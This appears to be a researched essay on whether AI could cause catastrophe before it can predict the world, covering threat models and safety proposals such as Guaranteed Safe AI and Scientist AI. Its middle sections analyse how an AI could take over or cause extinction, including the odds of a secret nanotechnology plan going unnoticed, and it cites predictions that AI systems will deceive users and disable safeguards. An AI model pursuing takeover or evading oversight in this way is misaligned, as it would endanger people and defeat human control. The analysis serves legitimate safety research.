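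On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, when planners had expected 6 million, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the designers had underestimated how much part of the fuel would add to the explosion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and about 665 islanders were overexposed to radiation.

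*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a US defense agency history, disputes the common explanation that the fallout was due to the unexpected size of the explosion. It concludes that the fallout would have reached the islands even if the bomb had been as weak as expected. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of similar size. The history also found that the designers had calculated an upper limit that allowed for 15 megatons, and had sent it to the test's scientific leaders 11 days before.

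This makes Castle Bravo weaker evidence about the bomb's power but stronger evidence about side effects. The planners failed to protect the islanders even though they had a rule that the fallout danger zone must not include inhabited islands, and the winds were within about 10 degrees of the forecast.

Studying what a nuclear war would do to the climate took even longer. The RAND Corporation assessed a nuclear war's environmental effects in 1966, but *Nuclear Winter Theory*, a 2019 conference abstract, notes that the study was secret. A 1975 National Academy of Sciences report considered dust from the explosions but, according to the American Institute of Physics, didn't fully account for smoke from burning cities and forests. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982. The next year, a team that included Carl Sagan published the study that made "nuclear winter" famous.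 Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes the study's main claim, that smoke high in the atmosphere could cool much of the Earth's surface for months.

By then the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads. In 1985 the National Academies attributed the new understanding to "unplanned, separate scientific developments". Their *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) still found major uncertainties at every stage, from the explosions to their effects on people. Nobody needed to resolve these uncertainties to build the weapons or be able to fire them.

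### Are these cases typical?

Nuclear weapons are an extreme example, and people remember technologies that caused unexpected harm better than ones that didn't. A fair test would cover many powerful technologies, including harmless ones and weapons that failed. Even a short search turns up several counterexamples.

People can do a lot of good with little prediction. Edward Jenner introduced smallpox vaccination in 1796 without knowing that viruses existed, and vaccination eventually eradicated the disease. Doctors could try the vaccine on one person at a time and see whether it worked.

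People have also predicted some dangers in time. Before the 1945 nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, 11 years before scientists reported the ozone hole. They didn't foresee the hole itself, but their rough prediction helped bring about the 1987 treaty that limited the chemicals.

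In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says the best objection to his own worries is that institutions have often dealt with new dangers as they appeared and may do so again. He replies that this works only if dangerous capabilities arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

Attempts to cause mass destruction can also fail. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. Its leaders wanted to bring about an apocalypse. They made several attacks with chemical and biological weapons, which killed dozens of people and harmed thousands but fell far short of their goal. In the Castle series of nuclear tests, one device fizzled, and the task force cancelled another after concluding from the results that it would not work.

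The counterexamples suggest that trial and error can replace prediction for both good and bad purposes. The asymmetry between causing harm and avoiding it is strongest when a small trial can't reveal the danger and the first full-scale trial could be the catastrophe. For example, nobody can test how a nuclear war would affect harvests without starting one. The lack of a safe test is a serious problem for someone trying to avoid a famine, but it wouldn't stop someone who doesn't care whether one happens.

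### What AI has added to hacking

Software is an unusual target because an attacker can often run an exact copy of it. The attacker can try attacks on the copy and fail thousands of times without anyone noticing, so they have little need to predict how the program will respond. Defenders can test the same copy, but they also have to get every important user to install the fix.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

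Criminals don't seem to need the best models to carry out cyberattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers used existing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

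This fits the argument about reuse and repeated attempts, since AI has increased the number of attacks with no sign that attackers can foresee the wider effects. But the same report supports the case for defence, because the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. None of this amounts to mass casualties or societal collapse. It shows that AI can make ordinary harm easier to cause, which is weaker evidence that it can make a catastrophe easy to cause.

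### Whether AI helps novices in biology

AI systems have done much better on written biology tests than novices using them have done in the laboratory. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published a test of practical problems in virology. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

The same year, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people wrote plans for a biological attack. According to its report, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training.

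A plan can be rated highly and still fail when someone tries to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

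The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI could therefore have been a slight disadvantage or a large benefit.

These results count against the idea that AI had already made biological catastrophe easy for novices by mid-2025. They are less reassuring about skilled groups with years to practise, whom the trial didn't test, or about the much more capable models available in late 2026. They also suggest that a lack of practical skill held novices back more than a lack of written information. People can gain that skill through practice without being able to predict how an outbreak would spread or affect society.

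## Which kinds of AI catastrophe need accurate prediction

How much prediction a catastrophe takes depends on who causes it and what they want. Someone who releases a disease doesn't have to know how the outbreak will end, but an AI that wants to run the world has to keep the world working. Safety researchers call the different ways a catastrophe could happen threat models, and five broad ones differ widely in what they require:

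| Threat model | What someone must predict | Room for error | Can trial and error replace prediction? | Does a failure give warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | Whether the weapon works and reaches its target | Large for side effects, smaller for the weapon | Often, if the trials stay hidden | Usually, if someone recognises the attempt |
| Accident by a powerful agent with poor foresight | Nothing about the harm | Unlimited, since the error causes the harm | Not needed | Only if a smaller accident comes first |
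| Disorderly breakdown among many actors | Nothing about the harm | Unlimited | Not needed | Often, but people may get used to small failures |
| Deliberate takeover | How people and rival AIs will respond, and how to keep power and chips coming | Small for a sudden takeover, larger for a gradual one | Partly, especially if people allow the trials | Usually for a sudden attempt, perhaps never for a gradual one |
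| Deliberate extinction | How to reach every group of survivors | Very small | Only at great risk of discovery, unless the AI already has control | Almost always |

### Why killing everyone takes so much prediction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a study that looked for ways an AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study and worked with an engineer and a mathematician, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

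The RAND team thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. It could not rule out extinction by disease, but the attacker would also have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. The climate route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tons of them could make the planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" but adds that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about. The AI would need only a rough climate forecast for such a plan, but it would need much better predictions about people because it would have to hide chemical production on a huge scale.

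Causing extinction leaves very little room for error. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8 billion people, an attack could miss at most one person in 1.6 million. But an attack intended to kill everyone could still kill 8 million people if it were only a thousandth as deadly as planned.

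Vermeer's team concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without human support after society collapsed.

The study is weak evidence about what a superintelligence might invent, since three people's failure to describe a conclusive scenario doesn't show that none exists. Its point about survivors is stronger, because any attacker, however clever, would have to reach people in many different places. But the difficulty of killing everyone depends partly on people still being able to resist. Critics of the study point out that an AI that had already taken control would have no deadline, so it could fail and try again. The RAND report also says, in passages quoted by The Sociable, that survivors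 of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. An accident could therefore lead to extinction later even if it couldn't cause it directly.

### A plan that has to work almost first time

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario is a plan to kill everyone before anyone can react. In 2023 titotal divided it into five steps:

1. Persuade people at a laboratory to help without making them suspicious.
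2. Design proteins that form a working microscopic factory.
3. Get that factory to build a more advanced one.
4. Use the advanced factory to make a weapon that reliably kills people.
5. Spread the weapon around the world and make it strike everywhere at once.

titotal asked whether an AI could complete each step in its first few tries, with almost no experiments. The first step looked feasible, because AI could already pass for human in short exchanges, though no amount of computing could rule out an alert employee. In the third, mistakes would carry little risk. titotal doubted the other three. Designing the factory means predicting how proteins respond to outside forces and signals, as well as what shape they take. Human bodies and their surroundings also vary too much for anyone to calculate in advance a weapon that works on everybody. titotal put the chance that at least one step is beyond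 practical computation at over 99%, while stressing that the judgments about each step were guesses.

An AI that can't calculate a step has to experiment. Experiments take time, some go wrong, and each one gives somebody a chance to notice. Suppose each of the five steps needs one successful experiment before the next can begin, and every experiment has a 2% chance of exposing the plan. The AI's chance of staying hidden then depends on how often its experiments succeed:

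| Experiments that succeed | Average number needed | Chance of finishing all five steps unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 82% |
| 1 in 20 | 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 0.4% |

In this example, better prediction helps the AI by reducing the number of experiments it needs. The figures assume that the plan ends once it is discovered, which may be wrong for an AI with copies on computers in many countries. But titotal thinks an AI would struggle in an open conflict, because people can live without electricity and would shut down power grids or bomb data centers if they had to.

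### The dispute over nanotechnology

A commenter on titotal's post who runs a molecular nanotechnology company largely agreed with it. The commenter wrote that simulations taking days or weeks often fail to match laboratory results, and that the computation needed for an adequate method would grow with the seventh power of the system's size. Building the first nanomachines would therefore take years of laboratory work, however intelligent the builder.

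Another participant replied that people had once said similar things about protein folding. The company's owner answered that AlphaFold 2 was trained on a large collection of measured protein structures, and that nobody has a comparable collection for nanomachines. The remaining disagreement was over whether existing data contain enough information to design nanomachines.

A third participant imagined 10,000 of the best engineers and scientists, with perfect memories and a billion years to think. They would have 10^30 FLOP of computation, equivalent to 10,000 frontier training runs, but could not do useful experiments. This participant gave them about a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology, while the company's owner was sure they would fail, and no one can run the test to settle it. Learned models of atomic forces have improved a great deal since 2023, which weakens the argument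 from scaling exponents. But someone would still have to build a new kind of machine part to check the model's predictions about it.

titotal looked at the history and technical problems of this research in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, also from 2023. Replying to a critic, titotal described it as an investigation of one method that Yudkowsky had proposed, and denied that it was meant to debunk AI risk as a whole.

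Critics had already objected that if one plan is impossible, a superintelligence will look for another. titotal replied with an example. Suppose someone says that a newly started AI with no outside connections could kill everyone within a minute using gamma rays. If a physicist shows that this is absurd and the person answers that the AI would think of something else, then no evidence could refute the claim.

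Proof that one takeover plan would fail doesn't show that others would, but the possibility of plans nobody has described isn't evidence that takeover is easy. Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve, so if the nanotechnology plan fails, that is some evidence that fast, secret and nearly certain plans are rare.

### Why takeover is partly constructive

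An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations, repair its data centers and make its chips. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, says that after enough deaths, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Replacing those people would be a huge engineering project. A single machine for printing the most advanced chips has about 100,000 parts, and a chip factory also needs pure chemicals, clean water and a steady supply of electricity. An AI without human help would need robots that could do all the mining, manufacturing and repairs. The asymmetry between attack and defence would then put the AI at a disadvantage, because it would have thousands of things to protect.

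Nanotechnology would also solve this problem. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky uses it to show how an AI could become powerful "independent of human infrastructure", since the machines he imagines run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from the air. If titotal is right about how difficult nanotechnology is, the AI could not use it as a weapon or as a replacement for human industry.

Taking control is easier than causing extinction in this respect, because the AI can keep people alive to do the work it depends on. Conquerors have usually left local farmers in place, and few could have grown the food themselves. An AI could also wait until people had built enough robots and automated factories for it to manage without them. A reckless AI might ignore its own survival, but it would then probably stop working before it had killed everyone.

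### Taking power with rough predictions

One reply to titotal was that people expect to lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen without expecting him to play perfectly. Likewise, an AI may only need to predict events better than its opponents do, and it can recover from some mistakes.

An AI may not need to hide its experiments either. When a company puts an AI in charge of a warehouse or a budget, the AI's mistakes become part of its training, and the company pays to fix them. Over time, AI systems could gain a lot of power through ordinary jobs like these, even if none of them planned it. Taking that power back might be difficult. Nielsen compares it to trying to turn off Facebook or X, where the powerful people and organisations that benefit from them would resist.

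Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals are in charge on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards.

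This definition describes who has power, however they got it. Both a sudden coup and years of handing decisions over to AI would meet it, but only the coup would need an accurate secret plan.

Christiano also sees a one-in-three chance that, if development doesn't slow down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These are one expert's judgments, and other researchers give very different numbers.

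Christiano argues that people would have very little chance of competing with even a system trained entirely inside a data center, which might have little experience of laboratories, ecosystems or foreign governments. If he is right, an AI could defeat people without an accurate model of the world. According to Patel, Christiano also thinks that building better graders, which score an AI's work during training, will help for only the next few generations of models. An AI trained to satisfy a grader gets a lot of practice at predicting what the grader will score highly, but has little reason to predict harms that the grader doesn't detect.

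The main counterargument is that there may be no single AI far enough ahead of the others. titotal expects many specialised systems with different goals, some of which would help people stop the others. Whether this protects anyone depends on how many of those systems are trustworthy and whether the rest would cooperate with one another.

### Dangerous technology in human hands

Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, human or machine, and that the debate about whether an AI would escape human control distracts people from this more basic problem. He builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that at least one cheap method of causing catastrophe exists. A superintelligence might quickly discover a method that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found.

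Discovering such a recipe could take excellent prediction, but only in one field. An AI might predict very accurately whether a device will work and have no idea what will happen once thousands of people own one. Someone using the recipe needs even less foresight, because someone else has already done the difficult science. Nielsen's argument therefore fits well with the claim that AI could cause catastrophe long before it can accurately predict the world, but the argument depends on the unproven assumption that such recipes exist.

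Nielsen also doubts that institutions will always recognize the danger in advance. Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior US military officers and a self-described expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen describes a more encouraging case, in which scientists had been working toward "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. They concluded that such bacteria might spread unchecked through the living world, so they published a warning and gave up the work. They needed only a rough prediction to decide that the risk wasn't worth taking.

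### Accidents and disorder

An older essay, AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, ranks accidents above misuse and plots by AI agents as a threat. It also predicted that AI would make little material difference to most people's lives, so its forecasts deserve some caution. But accidents are the threat that follows most directly from great power combined with poor foresight.

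An incompetent system would usually fail before it did much damage. An agent that is good at achieving its goal but bad at predicting the side effects is more dangerous. If it could estimate how inaccurate its predictions were, it might hold back, but its owners might still push it to act because a competitor's AI had already acted.

Many systems can also together cause harm that none would cause alone. Nielsen mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the markets in 36 minutes. Prices mostly recovered the same day, but a war or an epidemic would be much harder to reverse.

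*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes this kind of disorder as the most typical path to an AI catastrophe. Hobbhahn expects AI to improve from roughly human level to superintelligence over six months to three years. In his scenario, at least three companies are within six months of one another, so none feels able to stop. Governments know that AI is important but have no detailed plans for it. Everyone acts understandably given the pressure they are under, and blames somebody else afterwards.

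Hobbhahn lists five dangers that would all grow at the same time: war between countries, misuse, a company that becomes too powerful, a country that becomes too powerful, and an AI that nobody controls. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 0.4% chance per month of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The total risk is then about 11% over six months and about 51% over three years. A government that eliminated one of the five would still face a risk of about 44% over the three years. This shows why Hobbhahn finds it hard to say what people should work on first.

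No one in this story has to predict the catastrophe to cause it. Better prediction might even prevent it, if it let governments see where their rivalry was leading and agree to stop. Many Europeans expected the First World War, one of Hobbhahn's comparisons, to be short, but it lasted four years and killed millions of people.

### How poor foresight changes the risks

If AI becomes capable of destruction long before it can predict the world accurately, then misuse, accidents and disorderly breakdown deserve a larger share of the concern. A secret plan to kill everyone in one strike and a sudden takeover that depends on many untested steps deserve a smaller share. Concern about a gradual takeover should change little, because an AI can learn from experience while people are still handing it power.

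Poor foresight also makes failed takeovers more likely. An AI that compares thousands of plans will tend to choose one whose chance of success it has overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. An AI might also attack too early, titotal writes, because it expects a stronger rival with different goals to appear soon. People might learn a great deal from a failed takeover, but it could still be a catastrophe. titotal imagines an AI killing ten million people before anyone stops it, and the attack leading to strict regulation, better security and far more safety research.

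A critic replied that people would then build a more capable AI, and the danger would return. The outcome depends on whether precautions or AI improve faster. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. If each failure leads to precautions that make the next attempt a tenth less likely to succeed, the chance that any attempt succeeds is under 10%. If AI instead improves so quickly that each attempt is a tenth more likely to succeed than the last, the chance that at least one has succeeded passes 50% by the 22nd attempt.

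Small failures may not lead to precautions. Hobbhahn expects AI systems to deceive their users and try to switch off their safeguards fairly often, while companies keep using them because they are "really good at coding" and each incident looks too minor to justify stopping. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that fixing the failures of weaker systems might not prevent a catastrophe, because some problems may not appear until an AI is capable of killing everyone.

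The value of a warning also depends on the type of threat. A failed attack by terrorists or by an AI gives investigators evidence about who tried it and how. An accident with a self-spreading organism may not be preceded by a smaller one that people could learn from. A gradual takeover may involve no failed attempt, because people give the AI each new responsibility after it has done well with the last one.

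## Safety plans that rely on accurate prediction, and plans that need less of it

Many proposals for making advanced AI safe include a step in which a person or program predicts how an AI's actions will affect the world. If AI becomes capable of causing catastrophe long before accurate world models exist, people may need these proposals before that step works. Other proposals need much less prediction, though all need some.

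### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the plan that depends most openly on a world model. Engineers would place a checking system between a powerful AI and the world. It has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically what each output of the AI would do.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as a chance of killing anyone below one in a million per year.
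3. A verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The engineers don't have to understand the AI, because they check what it proposes. This avoids what Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the most fundamental difficulty in AI safety. They argue that no simple method can predict what a highly intelligent system will decide, because if one existed, the system could run it on itself and know its conclusion before thinking the matter through. The checking system only has to predict the effects of a proposed action, though this is still hard when the action is large.

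Dalrymple and colleagues compare their plan to the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. They rank possible world models by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
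| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates cause-and-effect models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they simplify the laws of physics without error |
| 5 | None, because the proof covers every possible world |

Most learned models of cells and weather are at level 1. Level 5 is possible only for narrow properties, such as a program never printing a password. Engineers can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of a robot's sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The verifier has its own scale from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Most of the lower levels are forms of testing.

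Even a perfect proof that a plan is safe holds only if the model it relies on is right, and the chance that the model has been wrong at some point grows over time. If the model has up to a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong each day, a proof that a plan is safe for ten years guarantees only a 69% chance that it is.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too.

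This argument comes close to denying that AI could cause catastrophe long before it can accurately predict the world. It is fairly strong for a sudden, secret takeover, which seems to require good prediction. But it doesn't apply to misuse, accidents or a disorderly breakdown, where nobody has to foresee the harm. Even an AI that succeeded in a takeover might predict guards and power supplies very well while knowing little about the oceans, and its knowledge might be stored in a neural network in a form that no verifier can read.

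### The dispute over certifying biology

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the main published criticism, Dickson (2024) points out that proofs apply to symbols, whereas AI systems act on the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal bugs, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, which means that even a perfect software proof would leave roughly 80% of the risk.

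Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson argues that proving it will never make a harmful virus would require simulating the virus in a whole human body for years, starting from detailed measurements of a body. In 2024, researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but thinks that many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

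Supporters say that Dickson attacked a stronger claim than they had made. Martinez Sune notes that the plan aims to limit the probability of failure, not necessarily to zero. A commenter on Dickson's post adds that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested only machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine can check each order against a list of known pathogens without a model of the body, but the list won't include a virus that nobody has seen.

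The most detailed reply is *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a supporter who helped to publish the original proposal. It argues that a model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it gives correct limits on what could happen. For example, a model can correctly put a room's temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, a checker could compare each protein of a new virus with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone, and the checker can show this without simulating a human body.

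This would save a huge amount of work, but only if the checker rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a virus has 30 proteins and human cells display 3,000 kinds on their surfaces, which makes 90,000 pairs. If the checker wrongly flags one harmless pair in a thousand, a harmless virus will set off about 90 false alarms, and the checker will reject practically everything. To clear even half of the harmless viruses, it could raise at most about eight false alarms per million pairs. A less sensitive checker would raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous viruses. Learned models also tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar cases, such as new viruses.

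### When a bound stays useful

A simple equation shows when it is enough to limit the possible outcomes. Let x be how far a system is from where it should be, such as the difference between a server room's temperature and its target. At each step, the new value is

x' = a·x + w

The number a sets whether deviations shrink or grow. The disturbance w stands for everything the model leaves out, and the modeler knows only that it lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If x starts at zero, then after n steps it can be no further from zero than

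0.1 × (a^n − 1) / (a − 1)

| Steps | Largest possible deviation if a = 0.9 | Largest possible deviation if a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 18.7 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 734 |

When a is 0.9, old disturbances fade and the deviation never exceeds 1, so a verifier can certify the system indefinitely without knowing any disturbance in advance. When a is 1.2, the limit on the deviation is still correct, but it soon grows so large that it is of little use to the verifier. A model ten times as precise would delay this by only 12 or 13 steps.

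Feedback can turn the second system into the first. If a controller measures x at every step and subtracts 0.3·x, the growth factor falls from 1.2 to 0.9. But real controllers have limited strength, so suppose this one can change x by at most 0.5 per step. From x = 2, the worst disturbance gives 2.4 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 2, so the controller can just hold x there. Above 2, an unlucky run of disturbances can push x so high that the controller can never bring it back.

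*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that relies on this idea. A powerful AI runs the system while a simpler backup controller stands by. The verifier only has to check that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in states from which the backup could still rescue it. In this example, the AI could do anything as long as x stayed below 2. Such a backup would be a good safeguard for a server room, but nobody has developed one for a self-spreading organism.

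Engineers have used such limits successfully in narrow systems. Ghosh describes a model of a data center's air temperature, built with data from about 100 sensors and used to control the cooling in a research facility. A mathematical bound on the model's errors certified when the controller could rely on its forecasts. But the certified forecasts reached only seconds ahead, and engineers had to recalibrate the model for each new building.

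Even in software, a correct proof can be about the wrong rules. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had language models write small simulated worlds as programs, then checked the programs. In three test worlds, the checked programs predicted all 24 runs of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted each step directly made its first mistake after an average of 2.3 steps and never completed a run correctly. When a weaker model wrote the programs, however, the checks accepted all of them, even though none followed the rules correctly in every case.

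It is harder to set limits on what people might do than on what air might do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. This works for a car near a pedestrian who walks at 2 meters a second, since the car can avoid everywhere the pedestrian could reach in the next second. For a new tax, the list of things people might do includes paying it, moving abroad and rioting. A verifier that required the tax to be safe in every case would reject it, along with nearly every other policy. One critic of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could set such limits on human psychology, and another called the idea that useful limits are feasible "risible".

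The reply accepts much of this. It recommends the approach for well-understood systems that chaos doesn't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains, and describes it as unpromising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Certification therefore suits stable, narrow systems. Elsewhere, a strict verifier would permit little beyond inaction. Inaction passes automatically if the specification counts only harm beyond what would have happened anyway.

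### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice with its Safeguarded AI programme, originally led by Dalrymple. Its aim in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that provide such guarantees.

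In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the purpose. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI models had improved faster than expected, so they would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work to software tools for writing and checking formal models.

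In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026), the programme's current director, judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. An earlier US military programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

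ARIA changed course because of fast AI progress and slow politics, so the change doesn't show that world modelling failed. Still, cybersecurity is the field where engineers can come closest to writing down the whole system. For subjects such as climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct. A consistent model can help scientists find mistakes in their reasoning, but they can't use it to certify that a plan is safe.

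### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI that understands the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a Scientist AI. One part would propose theories that could explain the available data and give each a probability, and another would use those theories to answer questions. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

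Suppose one theory has a 95% probability and implies that an action is almost harmless, while a rival theory has a 5% probability and implies a 40% chance of disaster. The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 2%. A system that used only the more probable theory would approve the action, but a guardrail that limits the average risk to 1% would block it. An abstract published by Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, describes a more cautious method that searches for the plausible theory that predicts the most danger. In this example, that method might treat the risk as 40%.

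This is a good way to handle known disagreements between theories. It offers less protection when every theory on the list is wrong, as when nobody has imagined a chemical's effect on the ozone layer. Like a loose bound, a more cautious guardrail will block useful actions as well as dangerous ones, because some plausible theory will usually predict disaster for an unfamiliar action.

Bengio and colleagues put much of their effort into keeping the predictor honest. They would restart it for every question so that it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. They would ask it to predict what would happen if its answer were deleted unread, to keep it from choosing self-fulfilling predictions. Their method favors simple theories, so a theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less probable.

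In July 2026 Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, released a formal argument for the safety of such a predictor, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). If the argument succeeds, people could trust the AI to report what it believes. That would be very valuable, because an honest predictor can admit that it doesn't know. But honesty wouldn't give it the missing measurements of a rainforest or a foreign government. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports critics' concern that the system may arrive too late, because the leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

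### Predicting what people would want

Some proposals require an AI to predict people's values as well as the effects of its actions. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed.

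In 2012 Paul Christiano described a more formal version called indirect normativity:

1. Record a great deal about how one person responds to different situations.
2. Define a mathematical model of that person as the simplest program that reproduces the recordings.
3. Imagine the modeled person in a safe virtual environment, with an extremely powerful computer and as much time to think as they want.
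4. Tell the AI to pursue whatever goals the person would eventually write down.

The AI would estimate the result of this process instead of running it, since running it could take more computation than exists. This is similar to how a mathematician can guess whether a statement is true before proving it. Some estimates would be easy. For example, almost anyone who thought about it for a thousand years would still object to murdering everyone on Earth, so even a rough estimate would rule that out.

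Harder questions require predictions that nobody can check, because the AI has to predict how someone would answer after centuries of reflection that will never take place. The digital twins captured little of what set real people apart, and researchers could at least compare the twins' answers with the real ones. The simplest program that matches the recordings might stop resembling the person as soon as the situation becomes unfamiliar.

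If people who start with slightly different opinions tend to agree after long thought, small errors in the model will fade, as they do in the equation when a is 0.9. If their conclusions depend on which argument they hear first, small errors will grow. Philosophers who have spent decades on the same questions still disagree, which is some evidence against easy convergence, although a thousand years of reflection might bring more agreement.

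Even an AI that knew exactly what to aim for would still have to predict which plans would achieve it.

### Small steps and monitoring

A cautious AI can avoid long-range forecasts by making a small change, watching the result and undoing the change if something goes wrong. Doctors adjust the dose of a new drug this way. The method works well when effects appear quickly and the AI is measuring the right things.

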